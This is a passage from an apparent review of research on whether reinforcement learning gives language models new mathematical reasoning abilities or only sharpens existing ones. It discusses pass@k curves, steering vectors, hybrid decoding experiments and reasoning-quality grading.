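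The starting model already solved about 5 per cent of problems with three functions, so sharpening could explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues reply that on hard combinations the starting model's pass@k is close to zero and that reinforcement learning raises it substantially. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in a small model pretrained on chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The researchers could check every step, and found that the model first became better at single replacements and then discovered valid ways to do several at once. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but much of what it produced was invalid.

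*Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of existing problems, linked so that the answer to the first was needed to solve the second, and then tested them on chains of three. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights got 74 per cent of the chains of three right, compared with 46 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show that the starting model would have failed with many attempts.

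Practice on separate skills is much less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reward on two mathematical skills usually mastered both but failed when a problem required them together. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training never rewarded combining the skills, and the first row of their results fits that explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

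Ma and Anand (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models learned single operations on grids of numbers and then had to write programs that combined two. After supervised training on one-step programs alone, GRPO produced no successful two-step programs. Adding up to 250 supervised examples of programs that could not be reduced to one step raised pass@64 from 0 to 33.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning after supervised training added only about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

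The two experiments may disagree because they set different tasks. Yuan and colleagues told their model which functions to apply and in what order, so it only had to carry out the steps. Ma and Anand gave theirs examples of inputs and outputs, and it had to work out which operations would turn one into the other. Yuan and colleagues' model also probably solved some pairs from the start, so many groups contained a success to learn from, whereas Ma and Anand's model had no early successes. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

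Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also looked for new strategies and found none. They taught models to solve arithmetic problems either forwards from the starting value or backwards from the result. Models that had seen only one method got better at it with reward, but made essentially no progress on problems that suited the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count better chaining of steps as an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues count a combination that solves previously unsolvable problems as a new skill. This is partly a disagreement about words, and a rat's lever-pressing routine raises the same question of whether a new combination of old steps is a new skill.

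### Starting from zero successes

The hardest case for reinforcement learning is a problem that the starting model never solves, because there are then no correct attempts to reward. Sun and colleagues created such problems from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining and asked a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to write the factories. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of these problems.

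Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. The model's score improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost none of its programs completely correct. They switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, and for about 450 more steps fewer than 1 per cent of programs were correct. Then accuracy rose suddenly, and the final model solved every problem in the test set.

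This is the strongest evidence here that reward can add an ability, because no teacher wrote any solutions. The result depended on partial credit, which gives more information than a pass-or-fail reward. Training with partial credit led the model to produce complete solutions occasionally, and the pass-or-fail reward then made them common. Small daily shifts can similarly move a songbird's pitch beyond its old range.

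The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where partial credit rose a little but the model never wrote a correct program. Practice on easier problems about matching patterns of colours could replace partial credit, but practice on equally hard problems that treated the colours as binary numbers could not. Partial credit also requires a way to score partly correct answers. A program can pass 7 tests out of 10, but it is hard to judge from a wrong final number how close a mathematical solution was.

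*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. Two of them tried to assign credit to separate steps within an answer. All four stayed at zero, and training those two about five times as long didn't help. Every method succeeded on a version of the task that the model initially solved about 20 per cent of the time. More elaborate ways of assigning credit evidently don't help when the model never succeeds.

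Sun and colleagues also tested how far learned skills extend, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on six separate skills, such as simulating a rotating or moving box. On combinations it had not practised, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems, compared with almost none before training. This is better than the results for mathematics in *OMEGA*, perhaps because a programmer can often combine two simulations by joining their code. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball's path repeats exactly.

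### Training at the edge of a model's ability

If a model can't learn from problems that it never solves, one remedy is to find problems just beyond its reach and give it a little help with them. Cai and colleagues do this in three stages, which they repeat three times:

1. They sample 256 answers to each of about 1,900 training problems, three times over, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
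2. They choose 20 to 43 problems, some that the model needs a little more than 32 attempts to solve and some just past the limit of 256. A teacher model writes a solution to each, and the model trains on these solutions. The instructions to the teacher ask it to check its work midway and to consider a second method.
3. They train the model with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both some it can solve sometimes and some near its limit.

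The experiments used five starting models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at least three of which had already had further training after pretraining. Across two AIME competitions and MATH500, the new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO training lowered it by 0.5 points. Before either kind of training, Llama 3.1 failed to solve 170 of the 560 test problems in 256 attempts. The new training made 90 of these solvable, but the model no longer solved 21 others that it had solved before. Ordinary training cut the same model's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18 points.

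The average gain needs some caution because it gives each AIME competition, with 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, with 500. The gain was about 12 points on the AIME sets and 5.5 on MATH500, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Two tables in the paper also disagree by 10 points on three of the new method's AIME scores, and with the lower figures the average gain is just under 8 points. Some starting scores are also oddly low. The model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 78 per cent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, compared with 94 per cent for an ordinary 7B base model. The test settings may have suited it badly, for instance by cutting off long answers, in which case training could have improved its score by making it write shorter ones.

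Cai and colleagues also calculate that a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. Some of the problems they label as beyond the model may therefore be ones it rarely solves, and sharpening could make it solve them within 256 attempts.

A more basic question is whether an ability counts as learned from reward if a teacher supplied part of it. Each model saw only 60 to 103 of the teacher's worked examples, far fewer than in ordinary distillation, and none were solutions to the test problems, so the model could not simply have copied the answers. But it could have copied habits, such as checking its work or trying a second method, that helped it on other problems. Distillation alone raised coverage in the experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The results of Cai and colleagues show that training can take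 a model past its earlier limit, but they don't show how much of that is due to reward, because the study did not test a model trained only on the teacher's solutions.

### What a solution to an open problem can show

Most of the tests above use problems with known answers, so the pretraining text may have contained something close to the solutions. Open mathematical problems seem to avoid this, because nobody has published an answer. If a model solves one and a proof checker confirms the proof, the model has produced something that wasn't in its training data.

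A new proof from a model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't show that the training created the ability, because a base model can also write things that nobody has written before. Suppose the base model would find a particular proof once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a hundred. The proof would be just as important to mathematicians, but on the definition used here the training only sharpened the model. The proof may also combine known techniques in a new way, which again raises the question of whether a combination is a new skill.

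A frontier model (one of the most capable available) also differs from its base model in ways other than reinforcement learning. Its developers may have trained it on worked solutions, given it tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and run many copies at once and kept the best result. To attribute a gain to reinforcement learning, they would need to compare the model just before and just after that stage, using the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and checker.

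If the trained model proves a theorem in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the earlier model fails in all 1,000, the earlier model's success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by Cai and colleagues' method. That is higher than the trained model's 0.2 per cent, so the developers would have to sample the earlier model many thousands of times to show a difference. They should also report the open problems that the trained model failed to solve, since announcing one success after trying hundreds of problems gives a misleading idea of the success rate.

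Any 2026 claim that a frontier model has solved an open problem supports neither side without this comparison. The result alone is good evidence of what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show which part of the training made the solution possible.

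## The case that reinforcement learning teaches when to use existing skills

Comparing a model's scores before and after training doesn't show what it learned. To find out, some researchers give the base model one ingredient from the trained model, such as its first word, while the base model writes, and measure how much of the improvement this produces. Their results support the view that the base model already has the separate skills and learns from reward when to use them.

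This account lies between the other two. Suppose a solution needs a check at five points, and the base model makes each check with a probability of 10 per cent. It would make all five in 1 attempt out of 100,000, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts. If training raised each probability to 80 per cent, about a third of attempts would succeed. The trained model would then solve a problem that its base model practically never solves, without having learned any new kind of step. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on what counts as one, as it does with combinations of old skills.

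### Directions inside a model

To test this account, researchers need a way to trigger a particular behaviour at a particular moment. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over passages where the model backtracks, meaning that it drops its current approach and tries another, and then subtract the average over all passages:

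$$u = \bar a_{\text{backtracking}} - \bar a_{\text{all}}$$

The result, $u$, is a steering vector, or direction. If it captures something that matters for backtracking, adding it to the activations should make the model backtrack more often, and subtracting it should make the model backtrack less often.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found activation directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction increased the corresponding behaviour and subtracting it reduced the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether these directions existed before the models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

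Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the backtracking direction in a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They collected reasoning traces from the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used another language model to mark the backtracking in them. They then fed the same traces to both the base and distilled models and computed a direction from each model's activations. The directions worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which suggests that they capture something that leads to backtracking.

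Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model increased backtracking about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The base model's direction did more than make the word "wait" more likely. But neither direction made the base model backtrack.

This fits the account only partly. If training taught only timing, the base model would already be able to backtrack but would lack a signal for when to do it. Instead, it had a possible signal but did not backtrack in response to it. Further training seems to have connected the signal to backtracking, which Ward and colleagues call repurposing. They tested only one direction at a time, so the base model might still backtrack for other reasons.

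The study also covered only one pair of models, and the trained one had learned by distillation, not from reward. The direction was present throughout the model's activations, including where the model did not backtrack, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. Some evidence also points the other way. Researchers looking for features linked to uncertainty and reflection in reasoning models found 46 that were absent from the base models.

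### Steering a base model through a solution

The strongest case for the account comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the answer and a trained model's activations determine which kind of step to encourage. The method has three stages:

1. They collected reasoning traces that trained models had written for about 12,000 questions and averaged the activations over each sentence. A small network, called a sparse autoencoder, sorted the sentences into a small number of categories, and another language model named them. The names include "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers".
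2. They gave the base model a trained model's traces and found the places where its most probable next token differed from the one in the trace. For each category, they searched for a direction that made the trained model's token more likely when they added it to the base model's activations. A second small network learned how strongly to apply each direction.
3. The base model answered new questions while the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the program added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

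The change at each steered position is

$$h' = h + \alpha(h,c)\,V_c$$

where $h$ is the base model's activations, $c$ is the category, $V_c$ is the direction for that category, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The base model's weights don't change.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried other values. It found the correct answer, 17, with $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, though it didn't prove that 17 is the maximum. The program steered about 12 per cent of the tokens.

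The 2026 version of the paper covers nine pairs of models. Four of the trained models came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, four from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, from both. The method recovered about 76 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning while steering about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. It recovered only about 11 per cent of the gain from distillation, although it steered 12 to 24 per cent of the tokens.

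We would expect this difference if reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its skills and distillation also gives it new ones. It fits the evidence that distillation can extend a model's coverage while ordinary reinforcement learning usually doesn't. But the distilled models' writing style may also differ more from that of their base models, which would make them harder to imitate with a few directions even if they had no new skills.

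How much is recovered also depends on how the researchers steer. In the first version of the paper, the method recovered 57 and 60 per cent of the gain from distillation for two larger models on MATH500, but only 3.5 per cent for Llama 3.1. Percentages can also mislead when the gain is small. An 82 per cent recovery on school word problems was 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gain.

### How much of the gain is timing

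The first version of the paper includes a test of whether timing matters. Venhoff and colleagues had also trained a general direction that they could apply throughout an answer, to capture what the trained model's writing had in common across topics. They then removed or scrambled parts of the hybrid and tested it on MATH500, with QwQ-32B as the trained model:

| What the base model received | Accuracy |
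|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% |
| General direction only | 76.8% |
| General direction, with random directions in place of the learned ones | 77.2% |
| General direction and learned directions, with the category chosen at random | 77.8% |
| General direction and learned directions, with the category chosen by QwQ-32B's activations | 84.4% |
| (QwQ-32B itself) | 86.4% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that correct timing is crucial, but the table supports a weaker claim. The complete hybrid gained 21 points over the base model. The general direction alone, which mostly made the writing more self-contained and more like a teacher's explanation, gained 13.4 of them. Choosing the category correctly instead of at random added 6.6 points, just under a third of the gain. So most of the gain here came from a change in how the base model wrote, which didn't depend on picking the right kind of step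 at the right moment.

These figures are also somewhat noisy. The same base model scored 59.4 per cent on MATH500 in another of the paper's comparisons, four points lower than in this one.

The 2026 version trains a direction for each category and a network that sets the strength, but no general direction. This may weaken the objection, although a category's direction can also carry style. In one distilled pair, 82 per cent of the steering on MATH500 was in one category, restating the problem. In the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the most common categories were ordinary steps such as calculating, listing the given data and planning. Backtracking was not among the top three for any of these pairs.

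### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler intervention, with no categories or directions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, using GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with no other training first. Their main test was the 120 AIME competition problems from 2022 to 2025, and they removed any 2022 or 2023 problems from the training data. Training raised single-attempt accuracy, measured over 16 answers to each problem, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

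The two models then write answers together. At each step, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they give the highest probability to the same token, the base model draws a token in the usual way. If their top choices differ, the program inserts the trained model's top choice. The trained model therefore chooses about 4 per cent of the tokens in an answer, and the base model writes the rest. The trained model acts a little like a gate on what the base model writes, except that it also supplies some of the words.

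Zhang and colleagues measure the result as a share of the gain from training:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

The hybrid got 18.4 per cent of single attempts right, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109 per cent). On MATH500, the recovery was between 87 and 107 per cent for three pairs of models, including one based on Llama. Power sampling from the base model, which uses nothing from the trained one, gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had already found something similar. It swapped tokens between 32-billion-weight models at positions where their probabilities differed by more than a set amount.

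Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always started "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this word alone by forcing the base model to begin with it and then letting the model continue without help. In another version, they also used the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed.

| Condition | Right in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
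|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The same, with the trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

One word recovered 35 per cent of the gain, but part of this effect may come from formatting. In about 43 per cent of the hybrid's answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat format instead of starting on the problem. The estimate is also uncertain. Starting answers with "Alright, I" raised accuracy only to 11.6 per cent, which is 17 per cent of the gain, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent across runs.

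The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. The base model's top choices at the same positions added only 1.5 points. Knowing where to stop sampling tokens therefore helped a little, but most of the benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model supplied.

### Why inserting "Wait" doesn't work

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with about 0.3 times for the base model. If training mainly taught the model to pause and check, inserting the word into the base model's answers might provide some of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for inserting it. Their main rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. This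 lowered accuracy to 6.3 per cent, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

The hybrid's successes show why the position matters. One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives sets of 67 and 51 pairs. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. The base model failed all 16 attempts, and two of them ended in 118. In one of the hybrid's successful answers, the base model's top choice after "118" was the start of a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". The hybrid then checked for overlap and subtracted the repeated pair, with the base model writing most of that text.

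This example best illustrates the idea that training teaches when to use a skill, because the base model could carry out the check but hadn't started it. A second example shows that good timing isn't always enough. The problem is to find a bound that holds however a rhombus is turned. A hybrid answer places the diagonals on the axes, and a borrowed "Wait" then leads to the correct objection that they need not lie there. The answer keeps the assumption anyway and ends with 959 instead of 480. The trained model also failed all 16 of its own attempts at this problem.

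"Wait" is also a small part of what the hybrid borrows. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times. These answers contained 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 per cent were words such as "Alright" and "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

Another 2.2 per cent changed a number. In one answer about a game where players may remove one or four tokens, the base model's top choice was 2, and the trained model's choices were 4 and 1. This is hard to describe as a change in timing, because the trained model supplied a correct value where the base model's most probable value was wrong. The base model might still have written the right value on another attempt.

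Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts well where training has changed it most. They marked the 10 per cent of positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most, and trained a small program to find them using only information from the base model. Given one such position and one ordinary position, the program ranked them correctly about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. But applying power sampling only at positions like these didn't raise accuracy. They conclude that finding the decisive positions is fairly easy, and that the hard part is choosing the right token there. Venhoff and colleagues put more emphasis on timing, which they see as the main thing a model learns.

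### Many attempts by the hybrid

If the base model supplies most of an answer, the hybrid might also keep more of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 512 answers per problem. They counted the distinct openings among 16 answers, comparing the first 300 characters, and found 15.6 on average for the base model, 3.2 for the trained model and 9.7 for the hybrid. The hybrid also solved more problems over many attempts:

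| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the base model had caught up with the trained model, and the hybrid was ahead of both. It led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It led the base model by 5.9 points, but the interval was −0.3 to 10.7, so a tie is possible. The 8-billion-weight versions finished in the same order, with 72.5 per cent for the hybrid, 68.3 for the base model and 66.8 for the trained model.

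To check whether the hybrid's advantage came only from having two models available, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write each attempt, using the trained model 92 per cent of the time and the base model otherwise. This mixture matched the hybrid when given one attempt per problem, but solved only 61.5 per cent of problems when given 256. Combining the models within each answer therefore worked better over many attempts than alternating between them, which suggests that the trained model's useful choices can be separated from the narrowing that came with them.

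The comparison counts attempts rather than computing time. The hybrid runs two models for every token, so the base model could make roughly twice as many attempts with the same amount of computing. The base model's score rose 9 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so another doubling might well close the 6-point gap.

Some of the hybrid's most striking results also weaken with more sampling. On eight problems, the base and trained models both failed all 16 attempts, while the hybrid solved each problem at least once and got 9.4 per cent of its attempts right. When Zhang and colleagues drew 256 answers to the same problems, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent. They had selected these problems because the hybrid had succeeded on them, so its early success rate was partly luck. They don't treat the eight problems as evidence of a new ability.

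### What a sparse signal can carry

Training may have added a lot even if a base model can do 90 per cent as well with only 4 per cent of its tokens changed. Suppose an amateur plays a 50-move game of chess, and a grandmaster chooses the two moves on which they disagree most. The amateur will probably play much better, but we wouldn't say that the amateur already knew how to play like a grandmaster. Changing two moves can help this much because the players would agree on most of the others.

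Most tokens in a mathematical answer are routine, and the two models give the highest probability to the same token at about 96 per cent of positions. Two writers of very different ability could easily agree that often. The share of borrowed tokens therefore measures how often the models differ, not how much knowledge those differences reflect.

An early token can also change everything after it. Once the program has inserted "Alright", or a check in place of a conclusion, the base model continues from text that it would rarely have written. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. Borrowing was most frequent in the first tenth of an answer, at 6 per cent of tokens, and fell to between 3 and 4 per cent in the second half. So the 96 per cent of tokens that the base model wrote depend on the 4 per cent that came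 from the trained model.

Venhoff and colleagues answer a related objection. They argue that about 15 directions can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems, so their method must be activating skills in the base model. This is a good argument about the directions themselves, which are fixed before the test. But the trained model's activations determine which direction to apply at each step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 12 per cent steered, those choices could carry up to about 470 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A three-digit number takes about 10 bits. It's very unlikely that the choices spell out answers, but they could easily carry hints about whether the current approach is working.

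Such a hint may remove most of a problem's difficulty. To check a step when it's wrong, a model has to detect that something is wrong, which is itself a skill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at noticing when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, learning when to use existing skills is closer to learning a new ability than it sounds, because the ability to recognise errors could itself come from reward.

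Zhang and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment to separate the effect of timing from that of the trained model's other changes. It would keep only the model's reflective words, such as "Wait", at the positions where the model would use them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts them equally often elsewhere. If the well-placed words did much better, that would support the view that training teaches timing. If most of the benefit disappeared when the model's ordinary wording and corrected numbers were removed, that would count against that view.

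The case would also be stronger if the improvement didn't depend on a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a step in that direction. Its method, ReasonMaxxer, trains a model only at positions where the base model is uncertain, using contrasts among the base model's own rollouts. The paper reports that this matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics tests, with far less computing and data. It also reports that reinforcement learning mostly re-ranks tokens the base model already favours. ReasonMaxxer still changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show that the base model could have made the better choices without training. But its training material comes from the base model, so the tokens can't pass on anything learned in a reinforcement-learning run.

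## What pass@k comparisons show, and why the curves cross

The sharpening account rests largely on the finding that a trained model solves more problems than its base model in a few attempts, but the base model catches up or overtakes it after tens or hundreds. It is not entirely clear what this pattern measures, because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so.

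### Right answers for the wrong reasons

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. If base models gain more from lucky answers than trained models do, the curves could cross even if training improved the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. They took the hardest problems that each model still solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5 per cent, and read every trace that ended in the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 such problems. The base model wrote at least one sound trace for 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its own. On a set of visual problems, both models did so for 7 out of 8.

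For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had a base model answer without writing any reasoning, and dropped each problem that it got right only occasionally, in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on those 18 followed much the same pattern as before. Among the hardest of them, the base model had a sound trace for 5 problems out of 6, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. (Yue and colleagues set aside a seventh problem for the base model because its trace skipped steps.)

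The two models did about equally well, which is evidence against the idea that lucky guesses cause the crossing. But six AIME problems are very few, and the result also depends on how strictly the reader judges the reasoning. One trace that Yue and colleagues print as an example of the base model's correct reasoning is about a town of 900 residents. Everyone owns candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, and the problem asks for the number $X$ who own all four. Adding up the owners gives 2,024, which includes one extra count for each person with two things, two for each person with three and three for each person with four. So $2{,}024 - 437 - 2 \times 234 - 3X = 900$, and $X = 73$.

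The base model's trace has the right equation. When the model gets a negative number of residents, it notes the error and starts again, the kind of self-correction people associate with trained models. In its last attempt, however, it adds up the owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel to give the correct answer, 73, but a strict marker would reject the trace.

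### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer and the reasoning are both correct, but is otherwise estimated like ordinary pass@k. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem, 3 of them are correct, and only 1 of those has correct reasoning. With $k = 5$, ordinary pass@k is 92 per cent and CoT-Pass@K is 50 per cent.

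Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a DAPO-trained version on five sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts. With ordinary pass@k, they confirmed the earlier finding that the base model catches up and sometimes overtakes the trained one. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised its answers.

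The reversal is clear only on those two tests, which together have 60 problems. On MATH500 and a set from another competition, the base model already solved most problems soundly within a few attempts, so there was little room for the two models to differ. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues think this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the DAPO training data contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

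In one flawed trace from AIME 2024, the base model assumes without justification that a rhombus is a square and still gets the correct answer, 480. The hybrid model failed to solve this same problem in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In another flawed trace, the base model writes down formulas for a distance inside a tetrahedron, never evaluates them, and states the correct answer, 104.

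A third problem asks for the chance that a randomly coloured red and blue octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. In the trace, the model counts 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22, but the errors cancel and the total is right. This seems unlikely to be luck. The model may have seen the answer during pretraining, though nobody outside Alibaba can check. For older problems, pass@k with many attempts may therefore partly measure memory.

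### How far to trust the grader

There were hundreds of thousands of long traces, too many for people to read, so Wen and colleagues graded them with another language model, which has 8 billion weights and was distilled from a stronger DeepSeek model. It graded each trace three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a trace if any, most or all of its three grades are favourable, respectively.

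The grader can make two kinds of mistake, with opposite effects. The first is approving flawed reasoning. If it does this 10 per cent of the time, independently on each reading, a flawed trace passes all three readings 0.1 per cent of the time, at least two 2.8 per cent of the time and at least one 27 per cent of the time. If the base model reaches the right answer to a problem by bad reasoning 50 times, the chance that at least one of these traces is accepted is 5 per cent when all three readings must approve it, 76 per cent when two must and nearly 100 per cent when only one must. Such mistakes raise the base model's score when it has many attempts, which makes a reversal harder to find, but Wen and colleagues still found one.

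The grader can also reject sound reasoning, which could produce a false reversal. It is told to look for missing steps, so it is more likely to fail a short trace than a long one with the same argument. It also learned from a reasoning model, so it may favour writing that resembles a reasoning model's. If so, some of the gap between the two models is a difference in style.

Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but mostly ones where the base model's reasoning was flawed, so their checks give little evidence of how often the grader rejects good work. They also report that at least one of the three rules was right in every difficult case they studied. This is a weak test because whenever the verdicts differ, the loosest rule accepts the trace and the strictest rejects it, so one of them has to be right.

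The hand checks and the grader support different conclusions on AIME 2024, but the models differed in size and the standards probably did too. A better test would be to have mathematicians mark traces without knowing which model wrote them.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer alone should favour sound reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of traces with sound reasoning, and suppose that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a sound trace is then

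$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, while the average advantage of an unsound trace is negative. If 20 per cent of traces are sound, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36.

These are only averages, though. Out of 100 traces in this example, 26 reach the correct answer, 18 by sound reasoning and 8 by unsound reasoning, and training reinforces all 26 equally. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of the reasoning behind those answers was still wrong.

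Their argument also doesn't establish whether the sound reasoning is new. Training may only have sharpened reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally, and a lead over the base model that lasts for 1,024 attempts might not last for 10,000.

### What a failure in many attempts means

Coverage differs from support, because a model can fail a problem in 1,024 attempts even when the solution is within its support in the strict sense. With unlimited attempts, both models' curves would in principle reach 100 per cent. In practice, the sampling settings can make a token's probability exactly zero. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than a temperature of 1 would. They also used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent, and gives the rest zero probability.

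Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and only the less likely one leads to a solution. At a temperature of 0.6, their probabilities become 97.5 and 2.5 per cent. The more likely token now exceeds 95 per cent by itself, so the program discards the other, and the model cannot reach the solution in any number of attempts. With two tokens at these settings, the program discards any alternative whose original probability is below about 15 per cent. If training raises the favoured token from 80 to 90 per cent, the program can no longer sample the alternative, although the model still gives it a probability of 10 per cent.

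These settings suit the base model in some ways. Yue and colleagues found that its scores fell at temperatures above 1, where its output became less coherent, while the trained model's scores hardly changed. They chose a temperature of 0.6 because both models did well there, but the setting that gives the best answers may not show everything a model can do.

They also tested whether the trained model fell behind only because its wording had become too predictable. On a set of competition problems, its entropy at a temperature of 0.6 was 0.22, compared with about 0.47 for the base model, so they raised its temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the base model. Lower entropy therefore explains at most part of the gap.

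### Equal attempts and equal computing

A comparison at equal $k$ gives both models the same number of attempts but usually not the same amount of computing, because trained models tend to write longer answers. In the AIME experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers were about twice as long, so the base model could make about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens. The base model caught up at 256 attempts when both models had the same number, but much earlier when they used roughly equal tokens. It solved 52.5 per cent of the problems in 128 attempts, against 51.9 per cent for the trained model in 64.

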